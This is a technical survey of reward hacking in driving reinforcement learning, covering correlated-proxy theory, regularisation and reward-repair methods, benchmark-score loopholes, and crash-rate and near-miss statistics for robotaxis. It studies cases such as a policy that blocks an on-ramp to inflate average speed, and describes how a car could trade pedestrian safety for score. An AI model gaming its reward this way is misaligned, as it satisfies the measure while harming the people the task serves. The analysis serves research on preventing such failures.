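Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) list the terms of both rewards in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. The proxy combines speed, acceleration and headway (the distance to the car in front) with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward has the same form but uses commute time in place of speed. It is "true" only by convention. The researchers need it to measure the harm from optimising the proxy, and the policy never trains on it.

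A policy trained to maximise average speed, as a substitute for minimising trip time, stops its cars on the on-ramp. Nobody behind them can join the motorway, so the traffic already on it flows freely and the average speed goes up. Speed looks like a sensible substitute because trips are short when ordinary traffic moves fast.

Suppose, for illustration, that 16 cars are on the motorway and four are on the ramp. If the four merge, the motorway cars slow to 15 metres per second and the ramp cars reach 10, for an average of 14. If the first ramp car stops and blocks the other three, the motorway cars travel at 25, and the average speed, which is the proxy, rises by almost half to 20 even though four cars are stuck. This happens because a stopped car counts as zero in the average, and faster cars can make up for it. They can't do so when the measure is commute time, because the stopped car's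 trip gets longer for as long as it waits.

Neither formula counts collisions. The merge experiments are about traffic flow, and they are relevant to safety only because the same thing can happen with a safety proxy.

### Why the agreement breaks down

A policy's *occupancy measure* μ is the share of time it spends in each combination of situation s and action a, with later steps discounted. The policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a)·R(s, a) over all combinations, where R(s, a) is the reward for each one. Training shifts μ towards combinations that the proxy scores highly, while R stays fixed.

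Suppose ramps are blocked 0.01 per cent of the time in ordinary driving, and that while a ramp is blocked, the proxy is 3 standard deviations above its average and the true reward is 30 standard deviations below its own. This lowers the correlation between the two rewards by only 0.0001 × 3 × 30 = 0.009, so the overall correlation could easily still be 0.8. If training then raises the share of time that ramps are blocked to 50 per cent, the average proxy reward rises by about 1.5 standard deviations and the average true reward falls by about 15, although neither reward function has changed.

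Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition. They start from a *base policy* π₀, such as one that imitates human drivers, and measure the correlation r between the proxy R̃ and the true reward R over the situations and actions that π₀ produces:

r = E[ (R̃ − J̃(π₀))/σ̃ · (R − J(π₀))/σ ]

Here J̃ and J are the average proxy and true rewards of a policy, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under π₀. If r is above zero, R̃ counts as a *correlated proxy*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy:

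J(π) < J(π₀)

The condition on r excludes cases where the proxy was never reasonable. Training a car on the exact opposite of what people want would give terrible results, but Laidlaw and colleagues would not call it hacking. The comparison with π₀ sets a threshold, so a merely mediocre policy doesn't count either. Under an earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, a proxy was unhackable only if it matched the true reward up to scaling, which hardly any practical reward does.

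One drawback of this definition is that whether a policy counts as hacking its reward depends on the base policy. Suppose crashes are all that matter and the base policy crashes once every 1,000 km. A policy that learns to crash once every 1,100 km has not hacked its reward, however many loopholes it uses. The correlation also weights situations by how often they occur, so it contains very little information about rare ones. Because crashes are rare, a high r is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise.

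### How far a policy can safely move

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how the true reward changes when a policy moves away from π₀:

(J(π) − J(π₀))/σ ≥ (1/r) · [ (J̃(π) − J̃(π₀))/σ̃ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ]

The first term in the square brackets is the gain in proxy reward, in standard deviations. The second is a penalty for departing from the base policy, based on the *chi-squared divergence* χ², which is the average of μ_π/μ_π₀ − 1 over the new policy's situations and actions. The divergence is zero if every situation and action occurs equally often under both policies, and very large if some that are common under the new policy almost never occur under the base policy.

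For a simple case, let one kind of situation go from a share b of the time to a share q, while everything else keeps its proportions. Then

χ² = (q − b)² / (b(1 − b))

The table uses this formula with r = 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. In the first column, the controlled cars leave wider gaps for merging traffic, which the base policy already did fairly often. The second column covers the blocked ramp described earlier.

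| | Wider gaps | Blocked ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time under the base policy | 20% | 0.01% |
| Share of time after training | 30% | 50% |
| √χ² | 0.25 | 50 |
| Gain in proxy reward (standard deviations) | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Lower bound on the change in true reward (standard deviations) | +0.06 | −35.6 |

For the wider gaps, the bound is (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.25)/0.8, or about 0.06, so the true reward must improve a little. Blocking the ramp gains over seven times as much proxy reward, but the theorem only rules out a fall of more than 35.6 standard deviations, and the actual fall in the example is 15. If the base policy had never blocked a ramp, χ² would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee.

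The bound is positive only if the policy gains more than 0.6 of proxy reward per unit of √χ². The wider gaps gain 0.8 per unit and the blocked ramp gains 0.03. The best gain available per unit never increases as a policy moves further from the base policy, so a little optimisation tends to be safer than a lot. A better correlation would help little here, since r would have to exceed 0.9995 before the bound for the blocked ramp became positive.

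### Keeping the policy near ordinary driving

The bound suggests training the policy to maximise

J̃(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

*Occupancy regularisation* trains the policy on the proxy reward minus a penalty for spending its time differently from the base policy. The penalty is smaller if the proxy is closely correlated with the true reward. Nobody can count visits to every possible traffic situation, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, called a discriminator, to classify whether a situation and action came from the new policy or the base policy. They use its output to estimate the ratio of the new policy's share of time on that situation and action to the base policy's share. The algorithm then lowers the reward wherever that ratio is high.

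A more common penalty compares the two policies' actions in each situation, which is easier to compute but can miss a gradual drift. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Small steering differences could similarly add up until a car leaves its lane. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of action penalties cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. The penalty that Cornelisse and colleagues used in self-play seems to be of this type, yet it reduced at-fault collisions in simulation.

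On the merge task, the base policy had a true reward of −2.28 thousand, where values closer to zero are better. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to −57.38 thousand, about 25 times as bad. Training with occupancy regularisation gave −1.15 thousand, compared with −0.93 thousand for a policy trained directly on the true reward. Regularisation therefore achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward did.

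These figures are all medians of five training runs. The action penalty did nearly as well on this task, at −1.29 thousand, so the merge is not a strong demonstration of why occupancy matters. A third variant compared only the situations and used KL divergence instead. Its median was reasonable at −1.34 thousand, but the standard deviation across runs was 22.6 thousand, so at least one run must have performed very badly.

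The reported results also use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A developer who needs a proxy would not have the true reward to make that choice. The formula for λ gives some guidance, but it requires r, which also depends on the true reward.

The penalty for departing from the base policy has another drawback in driving, because it applies to good departures as well as bad ones. It penalises a policy that brakes for hazards earlier than any driver in the base data, just as it penalises one that blocks a ramp. If the base policy rarely recovers from a skid, the penalty also makes recovery harder to learn.

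### Training against the worst plausible reward

Occupancy regularisation still relies on one proxy. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This sounds like an endless search, but the worst case has a closed form. If x is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations, the worst possible change in true reward is

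r·x − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − x²)

In the earlier example, this gives +0.07 for the wider gaps and −28.8 for the blocked ramp, slightly better than the +0.06 and −35.6 from the first bound. The new bound gives a more precise worst case, but both become positive at the same point, so it can't certify any policy that the first couldn't.

Liu and colleagues also tried a *linear* version, which assumes that the true reward is a sum of known terms with non-negative weights. The table shows their results on the merge task. The worst case is in standard deviations relative to the reference policy (their name for the base policy), which scores 0 by definition. The worst case leaves out situations that the reference policy never visited.

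| Policy | True reward | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1,004 | 0 |
| Occupancy regularisation | −666 | −19,600 |
| Occupancy regularisation, better-trained discriminator | −799 | −13,500 |
| Worst-case optimisation | −750 | −268 |
| Linear worst-case optimisation | −675 | −11,900 |

The true rewards are not comparable with those of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose base policy scored more than twice as badly. In the table, all four trained policies beat the reference on the true reward. Worst-case optimisation gives up some of that improvement for a much better worst case. But a worst case of −268 is still very poor, so a developer who didn't know the true reward could not conclude from it that the policy had avoided hacking.

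Narrowing the set of possible rewards helps more. If the true reward must be a weighted sum of speed, acceleration and headway, the worst case is −0.69 for occupancy regularisation, −0.06 for worst-case optimisation and +0.20 for the linear version. Only the linear version guarantees improvement, and only if the list of terms is right. The true reward includes commute time, which is not on the list. With commute time in place of speed, the linear version's worst case drops to −0.12.

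The worst-case weights can at least help a designer decide which parts of the proxy to check. For three of the four trained policies, the largest weight is on headway, the term closest to safety, so a designer might examine how the proxy scores close following.

Worst-case optimisation is also sensitive to the assumed correlation. Of the eight settings from r = 0.1 to 0.8, only 0.3 and 0.4 produced a better true reward than the reference policy. The other six count as reward hacking under the definition above, although r = 0.5 fell only slightly short of the reference. Occupancy regularisation beat the reference in six of its eight matching runs. However, Liu and colleagues selected one of the two good settings, r = 0.3, by its worst-case score, without using the true reward.

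Their work also suggests that the original method's good result on the merge task may depend less on the theory than it seems to. When they reran the method on this task, the discriminator's loss stayed near 1.4. A network that rates every case as fifty-fifty has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so the discriminator was apparently learning almost nothing. In their own implementation, the loss fell below 0.2. The better discriminator improved the worst case, but the true reward fell from −666 to −799.

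### Repairing the reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the reward and leave the policy free to depart from ordinary driving. Their method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, keeps the designer's formula and adds a learned correction g:

repaired reward = R̃ + g

The correction g starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward and pairs its drives with drives from a reference policy. A judge picks the better drive in each pair, and the method adjusts g so that the preferred drive gets the higher repaired reward. On the merge task, the first policy blocks the ramp and the reference policy lets cars join. The judge prefers the reference policy's drive, so g lowers the reward for blocking the ramp relative to letting cars join.

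A correction can match the judge's preference either by raising the reward of the better drive or by lowering that of the worse one. The method penalises any correction to the better drive, so it tends to lower the reward of the worse one. It also penalises corrections to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Without these two penalties, g tends to give too much reward to whatever the reference policy does, including its mistakes. The approach suits proxies that reward something too much, as average speed does when a ramp is blocked. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so the correction can still raise rewards that the proxy set too low.

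The repaired reward produced better policies than the reference in all four test environments. In every environment except the merge, the method also significantly outperformed every alternative in at least one round. On the merge, after two rounds, it performed about as well as a method that learns the whole reward from preferences without using the designer's formula. Two other repair methods used preferences about as efficiently on the merge when given the same penalties on g, which suggests that the penalties matter more there than the choice of drives to compare.

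Reward hacking did not return with more training on the repaired traffic reward. But in the diabetes task, performance eventually deteriorated, so a repair that works at first may fail with more training.

The experiment generated its preferences from the true reward, with some random errors, rather than from human judges. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free judgements and a comparison of every relevant pair of drives. The policy may also stop improving once it reaches that level. If the new policy already wins every comparison and the proxy ranks the drives the same way, nothing prompts the method to make further corrections, even if a much better policy exists.

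Pairwise judgements are good at detecting a blocked ramp, which anyone can see in a single drive, but they would be much worse at detecting a small difference in crash rates. If one policy crashes on one drive in 10,000 and the other on one in 20,000, almost every pair contains two drives without a crash, and the judge would have to choose between them on some other basis.

### Benchmark scores as rewards

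Driving benchmarks count collisions, unlike the traffic rewards, but a benchmark score used as a training reward is still a proxy with the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found a close match between the PDM Score and the Driving Score for existing planners. The match could be much weaker for planners trained to raise one of the two scores.

The formulas given earlier show what such a policy could gain without driving better. On the PDM Score, a car that stands still safely and comfortably loses only the progress points and scores 7/12. A car that makes full progress but fails the time-to-collision test also scores 7/12, as long as the collision would happen after the four seconds the score covers.

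The PDM Score also allows a lot of risk. Suppose a cautious path has perfect marks except for a progress mark of 0.6, so it scores 10/12. A faster path scores 1 if it avoids a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The faster path has the higher expected score whenever the chance of a collision is below one in six. This threshold applies to each four-second path, and a car plans thousands of them on a long trip.

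The Driving Score multiplies penalties, so each further offence takes away fewer points. On a completed route, hitting one pedestrian lowers the score by 50 points, a second by 25 and a third by 12.5. A policy trained on this score would have less incentive to avoid further offences as they accumulated.

A car that has driven 8 km of a 10 km route without an infraction scores 80 if it parks there, leaving aside any penalty for slow driving. If it continues, it scores 100, or 50 if it hits a pedestrian. Continuing has the higher expected score as long as the chance of hitting someone is below 40 per cent. Above that, parking has the higher expected score, so the car can improve its score without learning anything about pedestrians.

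Whether a policy learns to use these opportunities depends on the training algorithm and the scenes, and a high score alone does not show whether it has. Xiaomi's camera policy slightly outscored the human drivers on the PDM Score, though it had not been trained on that formula. It may drive slightly better than they do in those four-second windows, or its paths may just fit the formula better.

### The case for simple rewards

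One response is to drop the shaping terms, which a policy can learn to exploit, and train for longer. Jaeger and colleagues' comparison supports this. Policies trained on their simple reward did better with larger training batches, while the Driving Score under the more heavily shaped Roach reward fell to 2.

This resembles the motorway merge task, where a reward that looked reasonable produced terrible results when a policy was trained on it. But the two cases may have different causes. The merge policy became very good at raising its proxy, while a Driving Score of 2 could mean that the policy failed to learn much. The scores alone aren't enough to tell reward hacking from a failed training run.

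The simple reward also has the same optimum as the Driving Score, so its best result, 64, partly measures how well training raised the quantity it was meant to raise. An average of 64 also does not show how safe the car is. With the multipliers described earlier, a car would average 64 if it completed 64 per cent of every route without an infraction, or if it completed every route but hit one pedestrian on 72 per cent of them.

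Cornelisse and colleagues counted collisions separately. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions in simulation by two thirds, with no change to their simple reward. A reward with fewer terms gives the policy less to exploit, but in this case much of the caution had to come from human data.

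## Crashes, injuries and near misses as ground truth

A driving simulator registers every collision, so researchers can count them exactly. On a public road, a crash is recorded only if somebody notices it, thinks it worth reporting and writes down what happened. The resulting labels are the closest thing developers have to ground truth for checking a reward function. But every kind of label leaves something out, and the worst outcomes are so rare that there is almost no record of them for a new policy.

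### What each label records

| Label | What it records | Who makes it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | Place, type and rough injury grade of a crash | A police officer | Crashes that nobody reports |
| Insurance claim | Damage or injury for which someone wants payment | The claimant and the insurer | Harm nobody claims for, and recent crashes |
| Injury severity | Usually the worst injury in the crash | Often a police officer at the scene | Injuries that appear later, and often how many people were hurt |
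| US federal incident report | A crash with automation engaged in the last 30 seconds | The company running the car | The miles driven without a crash |
| Safety-driver takeover | The moment a person takes control from the software | The safety driver and the car's log | What the software would have done next |
| Traffic violation | A broken rule, such as a red light or speed limit | Police, cameras or software | Dangerous driving that breaks no rule |
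| Near miss | Road users who came close without touching | Usually software with a threshold | Whether a crash was likely, and how bad it would have been |

People can also rate whole drives, which the next section covers, and a later section follows one kind of violation, passing stopped school buses.

Police reports are the main source of data on human drivers' crashes, but many crashes are never reported to the police. On its safety record web page, Waymo cites a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes and 60 per cent of crashes with only property damage go unreported. Liability claims contain some information about who was responsible, because another party has to demand payment from the car's insurer. Studies that use them have to wait for people to file.

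Unlike police reports, the federal incident reports include too much. From 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required companies to report almost any contact involving an automated car. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports up to the end of 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They found that 1,692 records described only 977 incidents, partly because two companies often reported the same one. Nearly a quarter of the incidents had happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without what would normally be called a crash. In one, a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

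These reports are also weak evidence of who caused a crash. Teoh and colleagues judged from each written account whether the automated car was the main contributor, and accepted a label when two of the three researchers agreed. This makes the labels more consistent, but the accounts came from the company operating the car or its contractor. If an account left out a sudden stop by the automated car, all three researchers could agree on the wrong cause.

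When a safety driver takes over to prevent a crash, the crash usually doesn't happen, so developers can only estimate what would have happened without the takeover, typically by simulating it. A nervous safety driver also takes over more often, which makes the software look worse even though it hasn't changed. Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as automated driving if the safety driver had taken over only for a last-moment evasive manoeuvre. Otherwise, a late takeover could have kept the crash from being counted against the software.

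Violations are much more common, and software can check for many of them at every step of a drive, so they are easy to put into a reward. But a car can break a rule without endangering anyone, or crash while obeying every rule.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of seeing none in n miles is then e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

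e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

A policy with no crashes in a million miles could still have a true crash rate of up to three per million miles, at 95 per cent confidence.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a 2026 conference paper whose authors all work at Waymo, give the US death rate for 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 250 million. A fleet would have to drive 250 million miles without a death before one could conclude that it was no deadlier than the national average. A single death raises the requirement to about 395 million miles. (This treats each death as a separate event, and the national rate includes motorways, so it only gives the scale.)

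Demonstrating an improvement takes longer. The fleet would need to drive 1.25 billion miles without a death to show that its death rate is at least 80 per cent lower. Even a fleet that is 80 per cent safer would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one death in its first 250 million miles, which would make the simpler demonstration fail.

Injury crashes are far more common. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to conclude that a fleet does better. According to EVwire, Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week. If the whole fleet switched to a new software version overnight, it would cover 800,000 miles in less than two days and 250 million in about 14 months.

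A developer usually needs to know whether a new version is worse than the previous one, which is harder to establish. Waymo's cars are in about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If a new version doubled that rate, about 12 million miles would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with a standard statistical test. If it raised the rate by a fifth, the same chance would require about 245 million miles. The entire fleet would take more than a year to drive that far, and the company would probably have replaced the version several times by then.

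Scanlon and colleagues accept that a version may never collect enough miles for a proper analysis, and that nobody has settled how large a change makes a new version. They suggest publishing results for several periods, such as the most recent block of miles alongside the full record. Waymo's headline figures pool all data since driverless service began. If a faulty version doubled the injury-crash rate for 10 million miles, the pooled rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69.

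### Building a fair comparison with human drivers

A low crash rate means little without a human rate for the same kind of driving. Suppose people have 6 crashes per million miles in a city centre and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does three fifths of its driving in the centre should be compared with a human rate of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. If the fleet's rate is 3.5, it is 25 per cent higher than the human average but about 20 per cent lower than the human rate for the same mix of driving.

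When Waymo moved from early testing to a commercial service across San Francisco, the human crash rate for its mix of streets rose to over 30 per cent above the county's average. Waymo now weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive and leaves out motorways. It can't adjust for the time of day because the public figures on human mileage are annual averages.

Human and robotaxi crash rates must also be in the same unit. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, although each of them crashed after 100. A robotaxi that crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as they are, but looks twice as dangerous if the human rate counts crashes and the robotaxi rate counts crashed cars. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, which is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Scanlon and colleagues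 found several published comparisons that mixed units this way.

Unreported crashes are harder to deal with. One approach is to scale up the human count. If police hear of only 68 per cent of injury crashes, dividing the reported number by 0.68 gives an estimate of the total. Waymo does this for injury crashes, using the national estimate of the reporting rate, though it acknowledges that rates may differ between cities. It doesn't adjust the human counts of serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its own cars look slightly worse by comparison.

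The other approach lowers the robotaxi count by leaving out incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported. For each crash, Teoh and colleagues asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They judged that only 22 per cent of the 736 usable incidents met or possibly met this standard.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data omit uninvolved vehicles too. The comparison is therefore consistent, but it excludes crashes in which a stopped robotaxi causes two other cars to collide.

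### Waymo's safety record

Waymo's own researchers say it was the only company that had published enough mileage for a rigorous comparison by the end of 2025. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table gives rates per million miles. The crash counts were calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals don't account for uncertainty in the human rate.

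| Outcome | Human rate | Waymo rate | Waymo crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3 | 95% (85 to 99) |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | about 182 | 82% (79 to 85) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | about 80 | 82% (77 to 85) |

The gap is much too large to be due to chance. But the intervals cover only chance, and the correction for unreported crashes adds further uncertainty. Without the correction, the human injury rate falls to about 2.56 and the reduction shrinks from 82 to 74 per cent, which is still large.

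The figure for serious injuries rests on three crashes, so it could move quickly. It depends on police reports that Waymo has to request, and a case stays out of the count if the report hasn't arrived by publication. Some of Waymo's percentages for single cities are weaker than they look. It reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in three cities where it has had none, and the 3/n rule shows how much each of those zeros is worth:

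| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Upper bound on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Atlanta, the data are compatible with a rate more than 50% higher than that of human drivers. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

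The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end crashes, where human drivers would have had 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's total, and the company counts them regardless of who was at fault.

Robotaxis drive without passengers between trips, so part of the reduction in injuries could come from having fewer people in the car to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries did. Empty seats are therefore unlikely to explain most of the reduction.

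Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but it lets anyone download its crash list and its mileage by area, and its methods have been peer reviewed. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the latest peer-reviewed version, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The 271.3-million-mile results use the same methods, but they are the company's own update. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, an earlier paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles. That rate was based on only three crashes and had an interval from 0.09 to 1.23, so the later rate of 0.67 doesn't show that the cars got worse.

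### Independent checks and criticism

IIHS provides the best outside check. Carrier Management (2026) reports that in about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. If chance is the only source of error, the interval around the 68 per cent reduction is roughly 60 to 76 per cent. Deciding which crashes to include adds uncertainty, but the difference would disappear only if the researchers had counted about 203 crashes instead of 64.

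The study is a preprint, its data stop at the end of 2024, and its mileage figures come from Waymo. Its results also vary by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports reductions of 76 per cent in Phoenix, 71 per cent in Los Angeles and 35 per cent in San Francisco, but a rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

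Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes. The two studies count different things, so they don't contradict each other, but the gap is large. Streetsblog (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the low IIHS figure. Another likely reason is that IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the urban area, without giving more weight to the dense streets where Waymo's cars drive most. Either way, the San Francisco result depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark.

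Some critics consider the average human driver too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also reports the objection that comparing new cars full of sensors with an ageing human fleet mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Emergency braking seems unlikely to be the main explanation. Waymo says it halves rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one in eight. In a study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re compared 25.3 million driverless miles with human driving in recent car models and found 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims. Waymo lists the study as under peer review.

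A benchmark based on careful drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Simulated drivers are an alternative, but they have problems too. Olleja (2024), in *Towards More Reliable Pre-Crash Virtual Safety Assessment*, tested two models that a United Nations regulation uses to represent a competent and careful driver. In recorded cases of a car cutting in, one model generally reacted later than the real drivers, and the other reacted substantially earlier.

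Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that overall safety figures can serve as public relations and distract from unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Infobae notes that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months. Waymo says that in 41 per cent of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, so the count exaggerates the harm. But Koopman's objection is still valid, because a low average can hide a serious error, as it did with the night-time cyclists.

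Infobae quotes David Harkey, the president of IIHS, as saying that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large future expansion. Teoh and colleagues agree that reading every crash report by hand will not work for much longer.

### Near misses

These crash counts can rank whole fleets, but they are of limited use for checking a reward because they arrive months later and rarely label an individual drive. Near misses are much more frequent, and a *surrogate safety measure* quantifies them.

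The best known is *time to collision*, the time until two road users would touch if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = gap / closing speed

If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 2 seconds. If the car isn't closing, the time to collision is infinite.

*Post-encroachment time* applies where paths cross, and is the time between one road user leaving the shared area and the other arriving. If a cyclist clears a crossing at 12.0 seconds and a car reaches the same spot at 13.2, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Unlike time to collision, which is a projection, it relies only on what actually happened. But it can miss an emergency stop, because a car that stops just short of the crossing may arrive there long afterwards.

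Time to collision can overstate or understate the danger. In the example above, the driver behind can avoid the crash by braking straight away at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking and uses 10²/(2 × 3) = 16.7 of the 20 metres available. Two cars driving 5 metres apart at 30 metres per second have a closing speed of zero, so their time to collision is infinite. But if the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the other driver needs a second to react, by the end of that second the gap is 1 metre, the cars are closing at 8 metres per second, and the time to collision is an eighth of a second.

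*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) concludes that near-miss measures such as time to collision are reliable for ranking situations by severity, but not for estimating the absolute risk of a crash. The correlation between near-miss counts and crash counts varies with the place, the threshold and the study design. Researchers disagree about where danger begins within the range of about 1 to 2.5 seconds to collision, and many events below 1.5 seconds end without harm.

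Base rates explain much of this. Suppose, for illustration, that human drivers have one event below 1.5 seconds every 100 miles, or 10,000 per million miles. Waymo estimates that they have 3.77 injury crashes over the same distance. Even if every injury crash began with such an event, only about one event in 2,650 would end in injury. A lower threshold removes many harmless events, but it also leaves less data and starts to miss crashes that develop suddenly.

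### From near misses to a crash rate

*Extreme value methods* try to estimate how often a near miss would become a crash, using the pattern of the closest calls. An analyst records the lowest time to collision in each encounter and keeps those below a threshold u. Let y be how far an encounter falls below u, so that y = u means contact. A standard formula for the tail of a distribution then gives the chance that an encounter below the threshold goes at least that far:

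P = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here s sets the typical distance below the threshold, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/s).

This is a real advance on counting near misses, because the result is a crash probability that one can compare with actual crashes. But the estimate depends on a part of the curve where there are few or no observations. With a threshold of 1.5 seconds and a scale of 0.3, the formula gives these results:

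| Shape ξ | Chance that an encounter below 1.5 s becomes a crash |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% |

Ordinary data might well be unable to distinguish these shapes, although one of them implies that crashes never happen. Li and colleagues make the same criticism more generally, arguing that extreme value methods need strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify, and that they inherit the problems of the underlying measure. For the two cars 5 metres apart, no formula for the tail will help if the recording ends before the front car brakes.

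### How bad the crash would have been

A near-miss measure also leaves out severity. A car that touches another at walking pace and one that hits it at motorway speed both reach a time to collision of zero. To tell them apart, an analyst needs the speed at impact and the change in each vehicle's velocity, usually written Δv. If two vehicles stay together after a head-on or rear-end impact, the first one's change is

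Δv₁ = closing speed × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. Two equal cars that meet at a closing speed of 80 km/h each change by 40 km/h. If a car hits a van twice its mass at the same closing speed, the car changes by 53 km/h and the van by 27.

An *injury-risk curve* then converts the change in velocity into a probability of injury. A common form is

P(injury) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b·Δv))

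with a and b fitted to crashes whose injuries are known. Take a = 6 and b = 0.1 per km/h as made-up values. The risk is 1.8 per cent at 20 km/h, 12 per cent at 40 and 50 per cent at 60. If a policy brakes late and cuts the change in velocity from 40 to 20 km/h, the crash count stays the same but the expected number of injuries falls by 85 per cent. A real analysis needs different curves for different people and directions of impact, and for pedestrians it uses the speed of the vehicle that hits them.

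Olleja simulated what would have happened in near misses and everyday driving if the driver had not reacted, and found that the resulting crashes were much less severe than reconstructions of real ones. A developer who trained or tested only on such simulated crashes would therefore underestimate how much harm a real crash does. This would be an easy mistake to make, because near misses are the data that developers have most of.

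### Putting near misses into a reward

A reward that penalises only collisions gives no warning before the impact. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, add a penalty for risk at every step. While the car is driving, their reward is in essence

r = progress − risk − style/4 − comfort/16 − violation

Progress is the distance the car covers in one step as a share of the most it could cover. The style term penalises the wrong speed and straying from the lane centre, the comfort term penalises abrupt motion, and the violation term is 1 if the car breaks a traffic rule. When the drive ends, a different reward replaces this one: up to +50 for reaching the goal, −50 for leaving the road, and between −25 and −50 for a collision, depending on the car's speed. The collision penalty therefore takes some account of severity, but it doesn't use an injury-risk curve.

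Half of the risk penalty depends on fixed clearances around the car. The other half compares the gap with the distance the car would need in a bad case. For a car following another, the reward assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the car behind accelerates for 0.3 seconds before braking gently. The distance needed is

D = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

where v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the 0.3 seconds, a is the acceleration, and b and c are the gentle and the hard braking. With the published values of 6, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, and both cars at 6 metres per second, D is 7.4 metres.

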